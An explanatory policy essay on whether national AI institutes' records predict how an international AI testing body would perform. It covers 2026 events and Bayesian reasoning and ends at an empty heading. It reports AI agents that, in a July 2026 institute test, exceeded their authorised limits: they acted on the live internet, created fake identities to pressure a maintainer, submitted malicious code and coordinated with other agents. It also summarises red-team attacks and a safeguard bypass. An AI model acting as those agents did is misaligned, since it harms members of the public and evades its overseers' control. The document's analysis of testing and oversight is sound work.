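# How Far the Record of National AI Institutes Predicts What an International Technical Body Could Do

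## What are national AI institutes, and what would an intergovernmental technical body be?

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The first two were the AI Safety Institutes that the United Kingdom and the United States each announced in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2024, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had set up similar bodies. No worldwide counterpart exists, though in 2026 the UN Secretary-General, the British Prime Minister and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all asked for common standards or some form of international oversight. The record of the national institutes is therefore the main evidence of how an international testing body would perform.

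### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

An institute's main work is safety evaluation. Staff give a model tasks in an area such as hacking, chemistry or biology and observe how much it would help someone who meant harm. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together and found three other functions: research, work on standards, and cooperation with industry and other governments.

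The two main examples, in Britain and the United States, differed in size from the start. AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it soon had dozens of researchers. Its American counterpart had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff. The latest British budget provided another £500 million for testing the most advanced models, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though that sum must also cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

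Institutes also advise ministers. In November 2026 AISI briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks from AI, and Burnham asked it to publish the briefing letter. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, citing his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies.

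The institutes have no regulatory power, and Araujo and colleagues list this lack among the defining features of the three they studied. An institute cannot normally compel a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. It relies on pre-release access, in which a developer agrees to let outside testers use a model before the public can. If the results are alarming, staff can tell the developer, tell ministers or publish, but somebody else has to act. The government that runs the institute may hold stronger powers under other laws. Even when Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" at the end of November 2026, his government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

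The EU AI Office fits neither category neatly. It evaluates models and meets the institutes as a partner, but it also applies binding EU law across a market of 27 countries, which no institute does and few intergovernmental organisations could.

### Four kinds of international body

An intergovernmental technical body, or international body for short, is an organisation that several states create, with its own expert staff, to assess, test or inspect. In July 2023, a few months before the first national institutes appeared, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four forms such a body might take for AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access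 to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and AI models to work on. They also thought that Britain's taskforce, then still exploratory, might become a multilateral research effort, but it became AISI instead.

Their scheme needs rearranging here. The Governance Organization both writes standards and checks whether anybody follows them, and those jobs require very different powers. No institution is dedicated to testing, and evaluation is listed both as a research task and as a way to monitor compliance. This section omits the Collaborative because it deals with distribution. Sorting by task instead gives an assessment panel, a coordinator of test methods, a testing agency and an inspectorate.

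A scientific assessment panel reviews existing research and reports its overall findings. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN now has a 40-member panel of this kind for AI (*Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Such a panel needs good scientists and a body of research to review. It can do its basic job without a developer's permission, although Ho and colleagues expected it to have to resist politicisation and thought research on advanced AI was still limited.

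A body that coordinates test methods tries to make a result from one country usable in another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development does this for chemicals. It publishes test guidelines, laboratories do the testing, and member countries accept one another's safety data when the laboratories have followed the guidelines. The AI institutes have their own body for this kind of work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In July 2026 Guterres argued for such coordination, saying that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems and measure risk. UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre, quoted his remarks in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

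An agency that tests models itself would most resemble a national institute, and it has the fewest precedents. None of the organisations that Ho and colleagues cite as precedents mainly tests commercial products. The closest example elsewhere may be the World Health Organization's prequalification programme, which reviews manufacturers' data on medicines and vaccines, inspects factories and arranges laboratory tests of vaccine samples. Manufacturers apply voluntarily because UN agencies buy from the approved list. AI developers would have no comparable reason to apply unless states gave them one. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested a similar incentive in November 2026, when he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, as allAfrica reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).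 Ho and colleagues had earlier warned that their AI Safety Project could struggle to secure adequate access to models.

An inspectorate has a treaty right to check sites, records or systems in member states for compliance with commitments those states have made. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, sends inspectors to nuclear facilities to verify that states are not diverting civil material to weapons. An AI inspectorate could not begin work until states had agreed on commitments for it to check. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", but added that major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

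A call for "an IAEA for AI" can mean several things. Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, took the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as his models, as Human Resources Director reported in *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). He drew on the IAEA's coordination of safety and security standards, and also hoped for mandatory third-party audits of AI models. Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent for standards and monitoring, and its nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for holding and sharing a dangerous technology. A national institute's record might be good evidence about a testing agency but nearly worthless as evidence about a body like the fuel bank.

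### The calls of 2026

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). On 23 September, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common testing standards for loss of control and misuse. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, wanted a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke against countries "banding together" in a technological clique and forcing others to take sides,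 and he recommended open-source models.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the same meeting for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for companies and governments to share safety incidents. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Trump preferred a domestic arrangement, and the agreement that AI executives signed with him that month relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

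The American position matters more than one state's opinion usually would, because the United States is the home country of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning that they are based there and bound by its law. An inspectorate that the United States had not joined would have no right to enter their offices. Taken literally, though, Kratsios's objection applies only to a structure that would constrain development. An assessment panel would not do that, and neither would shared test methods unless a government wrote them into law. His words therefore leave some room for a body that does either kind of work, whatever he intended.

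Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He urged them to develop it within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common methods to verify risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Developing common approaches to testing would be a task for a coordinating body. It is less clear which kind of body would carry out independent evaluation, since a testing agency, an inspectorate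 or more national institutes could do it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press states to meet the one-year deadline.

Burnham's proposal followed on 30 November. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham announced no new organisation to do the checking. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham is opening its expertise to other countries, so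 a national institute would be doing part of the work of an international body.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) judges that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. An earlier Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), says that cooperation on AI looks nearly impossible under present conditions and considers how a crisis could change that. Neither assessment seems too pessimistic after the September meeting, where Kratsios rejected new structures outright and Fu supported cooperation but warned about who would control it.

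### Two inferences from one record

Even if states agreed to build an international body, they would still want to know whether it could do the job. The institutes' record can be used to support two opposite answers. One is that an international institute would work because national ones do. Burnham's plan relies on a version of this inference, since there would be little point in offering AISI's expertise abroad if it were useful only in Britain. The other is that an international institute would fail because even national ones struggle. Supporters of this view can point to the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill and to AISI's own letter on the limits of current safety methods.

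The same institute can supply evidence for both, because it can be good at testing models and have no say over their release. Both inferences assume that the causes of the institutes' record would also be present in a new body. That assumption is safe for some of the record. The weakness of safety methods is a limit of the science, so an international body's testers would face it just as AISI's do. Other parts of the record may owe more to the institutes' position inside a state, which gives them four advantages that an international body would lack by default.

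One advantage is jurisdiction. A government can pass laws that bind the developers on its territory, which may give its institute's requests more weight even when no law requires the developer to comply. Britain has this advantage only in part, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but Anthropic and OpenAI have theirs in San Francisco.

A state can also give security clearances to its own institute's staff far more easily than to a group of officials from many countries, some of them rivals. A clearance is a state's decision, after vetting, that a person may see its secret information. Clearances make classified partnerships possible, in which an institute works with defence or intelligence agencies. Those agencies may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that a tester needs in order to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

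The last advantage is closeness to developers, both personal and geographic. When Burnham wanted to know what Anthropic and Google DeepMind were seeing in their own research, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair, on a Saturday. Araujo and colleagues reported that the institutes had a close and productive relationship with industry, but that some analysts worried about the institutes' impartiality. An international body might find it harder to gain access to developers but easier to convince outsiders of its findings.

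If the institutes' successes depended on these advantages, those successes are much weaker evidence that an international body would succeed. A body without the advantages would probably do worse, unless it had others to replace them. A treaty could give it a right of entry that AISI and CAISI do not have, and rival states might accept findings from an organisation they had helped to run. Beijing is unlikely to accept a British or American institute's finding that a model is safe, given what Fu told the Security Council about cliques.

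## What is the institutes' record, and when could it predict how another kind of body would do?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency in the US Commerce Department, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models. The totals are not directly comparable, since an institute can evaluate one model several times, but both are high for bodies that cannot order a developer to cooperate.

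AISI has much more money than CAISI. DSIT, the British science and technology department, said in its annual report (2026) that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had access agreements with the major developers. DSIT's research plans gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. CAISI's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI can draw on more than its budget, though, because evaluators from across the US government may join its tests and a group of national security experts from several agencies regularly gives it feedback. An international body with the same $10 million would have to persuade member states to lend it such people.

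Some of the institutes' work is measurement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests and found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. More recently, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also published a study of more than 76,000 participants in *Science* on how AI persuades people.

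AISI's software may have spread more widely than any of its findings. Its Inspect program is free, open-source software for testing AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, some of them in the United States. Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics also use AISI's related tools, including one for testing models' hacking skills. None of these users needed Britain's legal powers or secrets to benefit from the software.

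### Findings that changed products

The best evidence that testing made a difference comes from two developers' accounts of their work with the institutes, both published in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI itself to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

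AISI's work for OpenAI took longer and went deeper. From May to August 2025, its staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to changes in the product or in the systems that monitor it. To make this possible, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents, and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

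Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. One of the institutes' attacks led Anthropic to redesign a safeguard instead of just patching it. Both companies credited the institutes' national security expertise and the depth of their access.

Developers have a reason to speak well of voluntary testing, since the alternative may be compulsory testing. Still, a company gains little by inventing serious flaws in its own products, and the accounts are specific enough to be credible. How much danger the fixes removed is less clear. OpenAI notes that AISI had information and conditions that real attackers would not have, and that some of the failures it found would have been much harder for attackers to reach. Neither company described delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding. The evidence therefore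 supports the claim that the institutes improved safeguards, but not that they controlled what developers released.

The institutes are also still finding flaws in models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

### The July 2026 incident and other failures

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an AI agent under test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

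According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent researched the people who maintained the open-source project, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

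AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance. Several of its own decisions contributed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them how they could and could not use the internet. Errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in runs without those errors. Nobody was watching the runs live. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the activity had been going on since 25 July.

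The institute described this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That is partly fair, since it did uncover the behaviour and published an unflattering account within days. But it found the behaviour through general security monitoring rather than the test itself, and members of the public bore the risk in the meantime. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It also scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, so the failure also set back outside testing in general.

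A private company made a comparable mistake at around the same time. Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, meant to keep a hacking exercise off the internet but configured it wrongly (OpenAI, 2026). The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. It therefore seems unlikely that AISI's status as a British government body had much to do with its own incident. The models had become capable enough to make a careless setup dangerous, and any organisation that tests them will face that problem.

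CAISI's failures look different. In April 2026 the government fired its director within days of hiring him. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped that the connection would bring it more money.

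In October, though, the AI company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had made through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing a benchmark lets others run the test, but it does not reveal the results of CAISI's own tests. In June a House committee advanced a bill that could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law and authorising its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

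AISI also had political trouble in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

### When a result carries over

Would an international body have the same successes and failures as the national institutes? Philosophers and statisticians have long studied this kind of question, mainly in medicine and social policy, under the names extrapolation, external validity and transportability. Here, "transfer" means the extent to which one institution's result is evidence about what a different institution would achieve.

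*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, discusses a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The project gave extra food to young children and taught mothers to feed them better, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh then tried much the same project, with disappointing results. In many Bangladeshi households, the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mother changed less. The Tamil Nadu project had depended on mothers being in charge of food, but nobody had needed to consider this until the project was tried where they often weren't.

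In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, a support factor for an AI institute is a circumstance without which the institute would not have achieved a given result. Each of the four national advantages (jurisdiction, clearances, classified partnerships and closeness to developers) might be a support factor for some results and irrelevant to others.

The example also shows why it matters how one describes a cause. "Teaching mothers improves children's diets" was much less true in one place than in the other, but "teaching whoever controls the food improves children's diets" might have been true in both. Suppose that developers cooperate with CAISI partly because American law could make their lives difficult. One could conclude that access requires home-country law, or, more broadly, that developers grant access when refusing would harm their interests. If the broader description is right, a treaty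 or a rule about market access might have the same effect. But if developers cooperate because they trust officials from their own country with their secrets, a treaty would be a poor substitute.

Finding out which description is right can involve circular reasoning, as the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know whether results from one population apply to another, researchers must know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew that much about the second population, they would hardly need the results from the first. Steel avoids this problem by tracing the steps by which a cause produces its effect, then comparing the two populations only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Toxicologists can do this when they choose an animal for studying a poison. If rats process the poison as humans do at the crucial steps and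 mice do not, rats are the better guide.

Testing an AI model also has steps. The institute gets access, runs the test, interprets the results and persuades the developer to act on them. An international body with competent staff would probably run a test in much the same way as AISI does, so a comparison can concentrate on the other three steps. The body might struggle to get access, and it might lack the secret knowledge needed to interpret some results. It might also find it harder to persuade developers without weekly meetings like those AISI had with OpenAI.

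Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave the problem a mathematical form in a series of papers from 2011 onwards. They draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark the places where the two populations differ. The diagram then shows whether data from one population can answer a question about the other, and how to adjust them. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic z is, and the formula is:

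P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the action, y is the result, and the asterisk marks the new population. The prediction is the average of the old population's success rates for each type of case, weighted by the new population's mix of types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers in an institute's home country grant 90% of its requests for access and foreign developers grant 50%. If it sends half its requests to each group, its overall success rate is 70%. An international body with no home country would be foreign to every developer, so the better prediction for it is 50%.

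This calculation assumes that developers would treat an international body like a foreign government's institute, but they might treat it better or worse. It also needs cases of each type. If every classified weapons test so far has involved staff with security clearances, there is no data from which to estimate the success rate of classified tests without such staff.

### The domestic analogy

*The Domestic Analogy and World Order Proposals* (1989), by the international relations scholar Hidemi Suganami, examines plans for world order from the early nineteenth century onwards. Many of them assumed that what keeps order within a state would also keep order between states, so that countries need courts and police just as citizens do. Suganami calls this the domestic analogy and treats it as a presumption. Similarities between the two settings give some reason to expect the same institution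 to work in both, but further facts can overturn that expectation. A proposal for "an AISI for the world" relies on this analogy.

AI institutes have no power to enforce anything, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without an order from anyone. The usual objection to comparing national and international bodies, that no government stands above states, therefore applies less to institutes than to courts. Police will enforce a domestic court's judgment, whereas a state that dislikes an international ruling can often ignore it. How well the comparison holds for institutes depends mainly on whether developers cooperate because they fear legislation.

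The international relations theorist Hedley Bull had a different objection. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that states are not like individuals. They are less vulnerable to a single attack, differ far more in strength, and can keep order without a common government, through means such as diplomacy and the balance of power. If Bull is right, the analogy can make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. A state might admit international inspectors because its rival has done so too. No domestic institute relies on that motive, so the institutes' record contains no evidence about how well it would work.

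### What each result seems to need

The table below applies these ideas to the institutes' record. The conditions are inferences from how the institutes did the work, since nobody has tested how an institute performs after losing only one of its advantages.

| Result | Conditions it seems to need | What an international body would lack by default |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source tools such as Inspect | Good engineers and steady funding | Very little |
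| Comparisons of open-weight and closed models | Skilled staff, computing power and ordinary access to the closed models | Little, unless the test tasks draw on secret information |
| Public research, such as the persuasion study | Researchers, participants and models to study | Little |
| Flaws found in a released product | Expert attackers, permission to probe and a developer willing to fix what they find | An established relationship with the developer |
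| Tests of unreleased models | An agreement with the developer, secure handling of the model and perhaps a home government's influence | The influence, and perhaps the agreement |
| Repeated attacks on unreleased safeguards | The same, plus internal documents, months of close contact and some national security expertise | The closeness and much of the expertise |
| Crisis exercises with security agencies | A place inside the government and the agencies' trust | Nearly everything |
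| Classified weapons tests | Cleared staff, secure sites, secret knowledge and a developer's agreement to take part | Nearly everything except technical skill |

The institutes' results should transfer well to an international body when they depend little on a particular state's resources. Such a body could start using Inspect immediately, for example, because anyone can download it. The testing in classified environments that the NIST agreements allow for would probably transfer less well, because most of what makes it possible belongs to a particular state.

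The middle rows are the hardest to judge. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI described the team's expertise as a combination of cybersecurity and AI agent security. Many people outside government have those skills, so an international team might well have found the same flaws, perhaps more slowly. AISI's work on biological safeguards would be harder to reproduce because it depended on special access, which OpenAI may have been willing to give only to what it called "allied governments".

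AISI's staffing also reflects several conditions at once. Its employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and it names senior leaders who came from GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An international body could recruit from the companies if it paid enough, but would find it harder to recruit a former intelligence official whom every member state trusted.

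### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks a proposed international body has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of getting regular pre-release access to new models, then learns that the national institutes have got such access. How far this should raise their estimate depends heavily on why the institutes got it.

How well a national institute's success predicts an international body's depends on how likely the national success was if the international body would succeed, and how likely it was if the international body would fail. In the first case it was very likely, say 90%, because whatever would persuade developers to admit an international body would probably persuade them to admit a national institute. In the second case, the probability depends on why developers grant access.

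Suppose first that access rests on developers' general willingness to let outsiders test their models. A world in which the international body would fail is then probably one in which developers are unwilling, and national institutes would usually fail there too. Let the probability of national success in that world be 30%. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

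Now suppose that access rests on home-country law. National institutes would then usually succeed even in a world where the international body would fail, because they have the law and it does not. Let the probability be 82%:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.82) = 0.27 / 0.844 ≈ 32%

If willingness explains access, the same success nearly doubles the estimate, because the ratio between the two probabilities of national success is 3 to 1. If the law explains access, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, so the success hardly changes the estimate.

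Someone who finds both explanations equally likely should average 30% and 82%, which gives 56%, and put that into the formula:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.56) = 0.27 / 0.662 ≈ 41%

This is a little lower than 44%, the midpoint between the two earlier answers, because national success was more likely if the law explains access. Seeing that success therefore raises the probability of the legal explanation from 50% to about 64%, and under that explanation, national success is the weakest evidence of how an international body would do.

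The numbers are not evidence about AI institutes. A reader who thinks developers would welcome an international body might start at 60%, and one who doubts Washington would allow it might start at 5%. Either reader would learn more from finding out why the existing national successes happened than from counting more of the same kind, because forty evaluations under the same agreements with the same few companies are not forty independent pieces of evidence.

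### Success and failure are unequal evidence

Failures can be more informative than successes. When a swimmer crosses a lake in a life jacket, we learn little about whether someone could cross without one, but if the swimmer has to turn back despite the life jacket, we have reason to doubt it.

With the same numbers, if home-country law explains access, the national institutes' success raises the estimate for an international body only from 30% to 32%. Their failure would have lowered it to about 19%, because if institutes failed even with legal backing, a body without it would be less likely to succeed.

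But the inference from failure works only if the institute's advantages over an international body helped with the task, or at least did not make it harder. The July incident meets this condition fairly well. AISI's budget, security staff and good relations with developers should all have made a containment failure less likely, and it happened anyway. A newer and poorer international body would have had no obvious protection from the same mistake. However, it would start with the lessons AISI and Irregular have learned, so the incident is better evidence of how difficult safe testing is than of how often a future body would get it wrong.

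It is unclear whether CAISI's troubles help predict how an international body would do. CAISI's place inside the executive branch gives it secure facilities and experts on loan, but it also lets the White House ask CAISI's staff to report there and lets the administration fire its director within days. This closeness helped with testing but probably also made these troubles more likely. An international body would not be under the White House's control. If American politics would have disrupted CAISI whether or not an international body could succeed, the disruption is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%.

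Politics could still hamper an international body. Member states could withhold its funds or quarrel over its director, and Fu Cong's remarks to the Security Council suggest that they would quarrel over much else. But this reason for pessimism comes from how states behave, and CAISI's staffing problems would add little to it.

No institute has blocked a release, but this is not a failure of performance, since none has the power to. It should not count against an international body with stronger powers. Nor does AISI's skill at finding flaws show that such a body would use those powers wisely.

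### The limits of the evidence

The sample is very small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organisations like AISI, but most of the detailed results come from AISI and CAISI. The institutes are also not independent of one another. Britain often helped to set up the others, several of them use its software, and they want to test the same models from the same few companies. If developers became less willing to allow outside testing, most of the institutes would do worse at the same time.

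The institutes' histories are also short. The oldest are three years old, and they have worked at a time when leading developers mostly wanted to appear cooperative. There is no record yet of how an institute copes when a major developer refuses access for years, or of what happens after a serious accident with a model that an institute had tested and found acceptable.

Much of what the institutes have learned is also secret. Some of CAISI's 40 evaluations concern models the public has never seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the testers missed anything. The published cases may be unusually good ones, since a developer and an institute can both gain from announcing a flaw they found and fixed together, while a flaw the developer declined to fix would be awkward to announce jointly. AISI's incident report shows that institutes do sometimes publish bad news, although GitHub and the people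 the agents had contacted already knew part of that story.

Finally, only governments willing to pay for institutes founded them. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that China's nearest equivalent, a network of organisations working on AI safety, appeared to have little government involvement. The record therefore comes from countries already interested in testing, most of them allies of the United States. An international body would also exist only if some governments wanted it, so this bias matters less for a body made up of a small group of willing states. It matters a great deal for a body that includes governments which joined reluctantly, or that deals with developers in a country that did not join.

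## How much of the record depends on domestic law?

No law obliged developers to let AISI or CAISI test their unreleased models. A company may still agree because of what the government could do if the company refused. Governments can regulate a developer, subpoena its records, stop buying its products or restrict who may use them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote of negotiation "in the shadow of hierarchy", where one side could give orders but prefers to bargain.

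Put simply, a developer has reason to accept voluntary testing when:

c < b + p × L

Here c is the burden of testing on the company, including staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. b is the direct benefit, which includes free help from expert attackers. L is what the company would lose if the government acted against it, and p is how much a refusal would raise the chance of that. An international body could offer a benefit much like AISI's, but it could not threaten anyone unless a member state would act on its behalf. Without such a state, p × L would be close to zero. The institutes' access is therefore good evidence about such a body only if b alone exceeds c.

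Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but the American government made its side of the bargain unusually clear in June 2026. It announced a voluntary scheme for advanced models on 2 June and barred foreigners from using two such models on 12 June.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created the scheme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide what counted as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building qualified. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", some of whom the two sides would choose together. That deadline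 applies to a limited release, for example to electricity companies, and the order sets no timetable for the public release.

It also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the section on these models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI. The disclaimer limits only what that section can authorise, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Those developers had a new reason to take part ten days after Trump signed the order.

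### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one.

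Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with a letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a licence before providing either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

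Anthropic disagreed with the White House about the danger, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

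Over the next two weeks, Anthropic built a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the same announcement, the company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power.

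The directive probably enlarged an existing arrangement, although the timing makes it look as if the threat produced the access. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and American officials had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Because the directive targeted a company that had been cooperating, it gives other developers less reason to expect that cooperation will keep them out of trouble.

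Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was more direct about the lesson and came close to stating p × L openly. At a congressional hearing in July, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler also named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore be giving the government evidence for restricting that model. This raises c as well as p × L, and developers might tell a body with no power to restrict anything some things they would not tell CAISI.

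### Does this amount to licensing?

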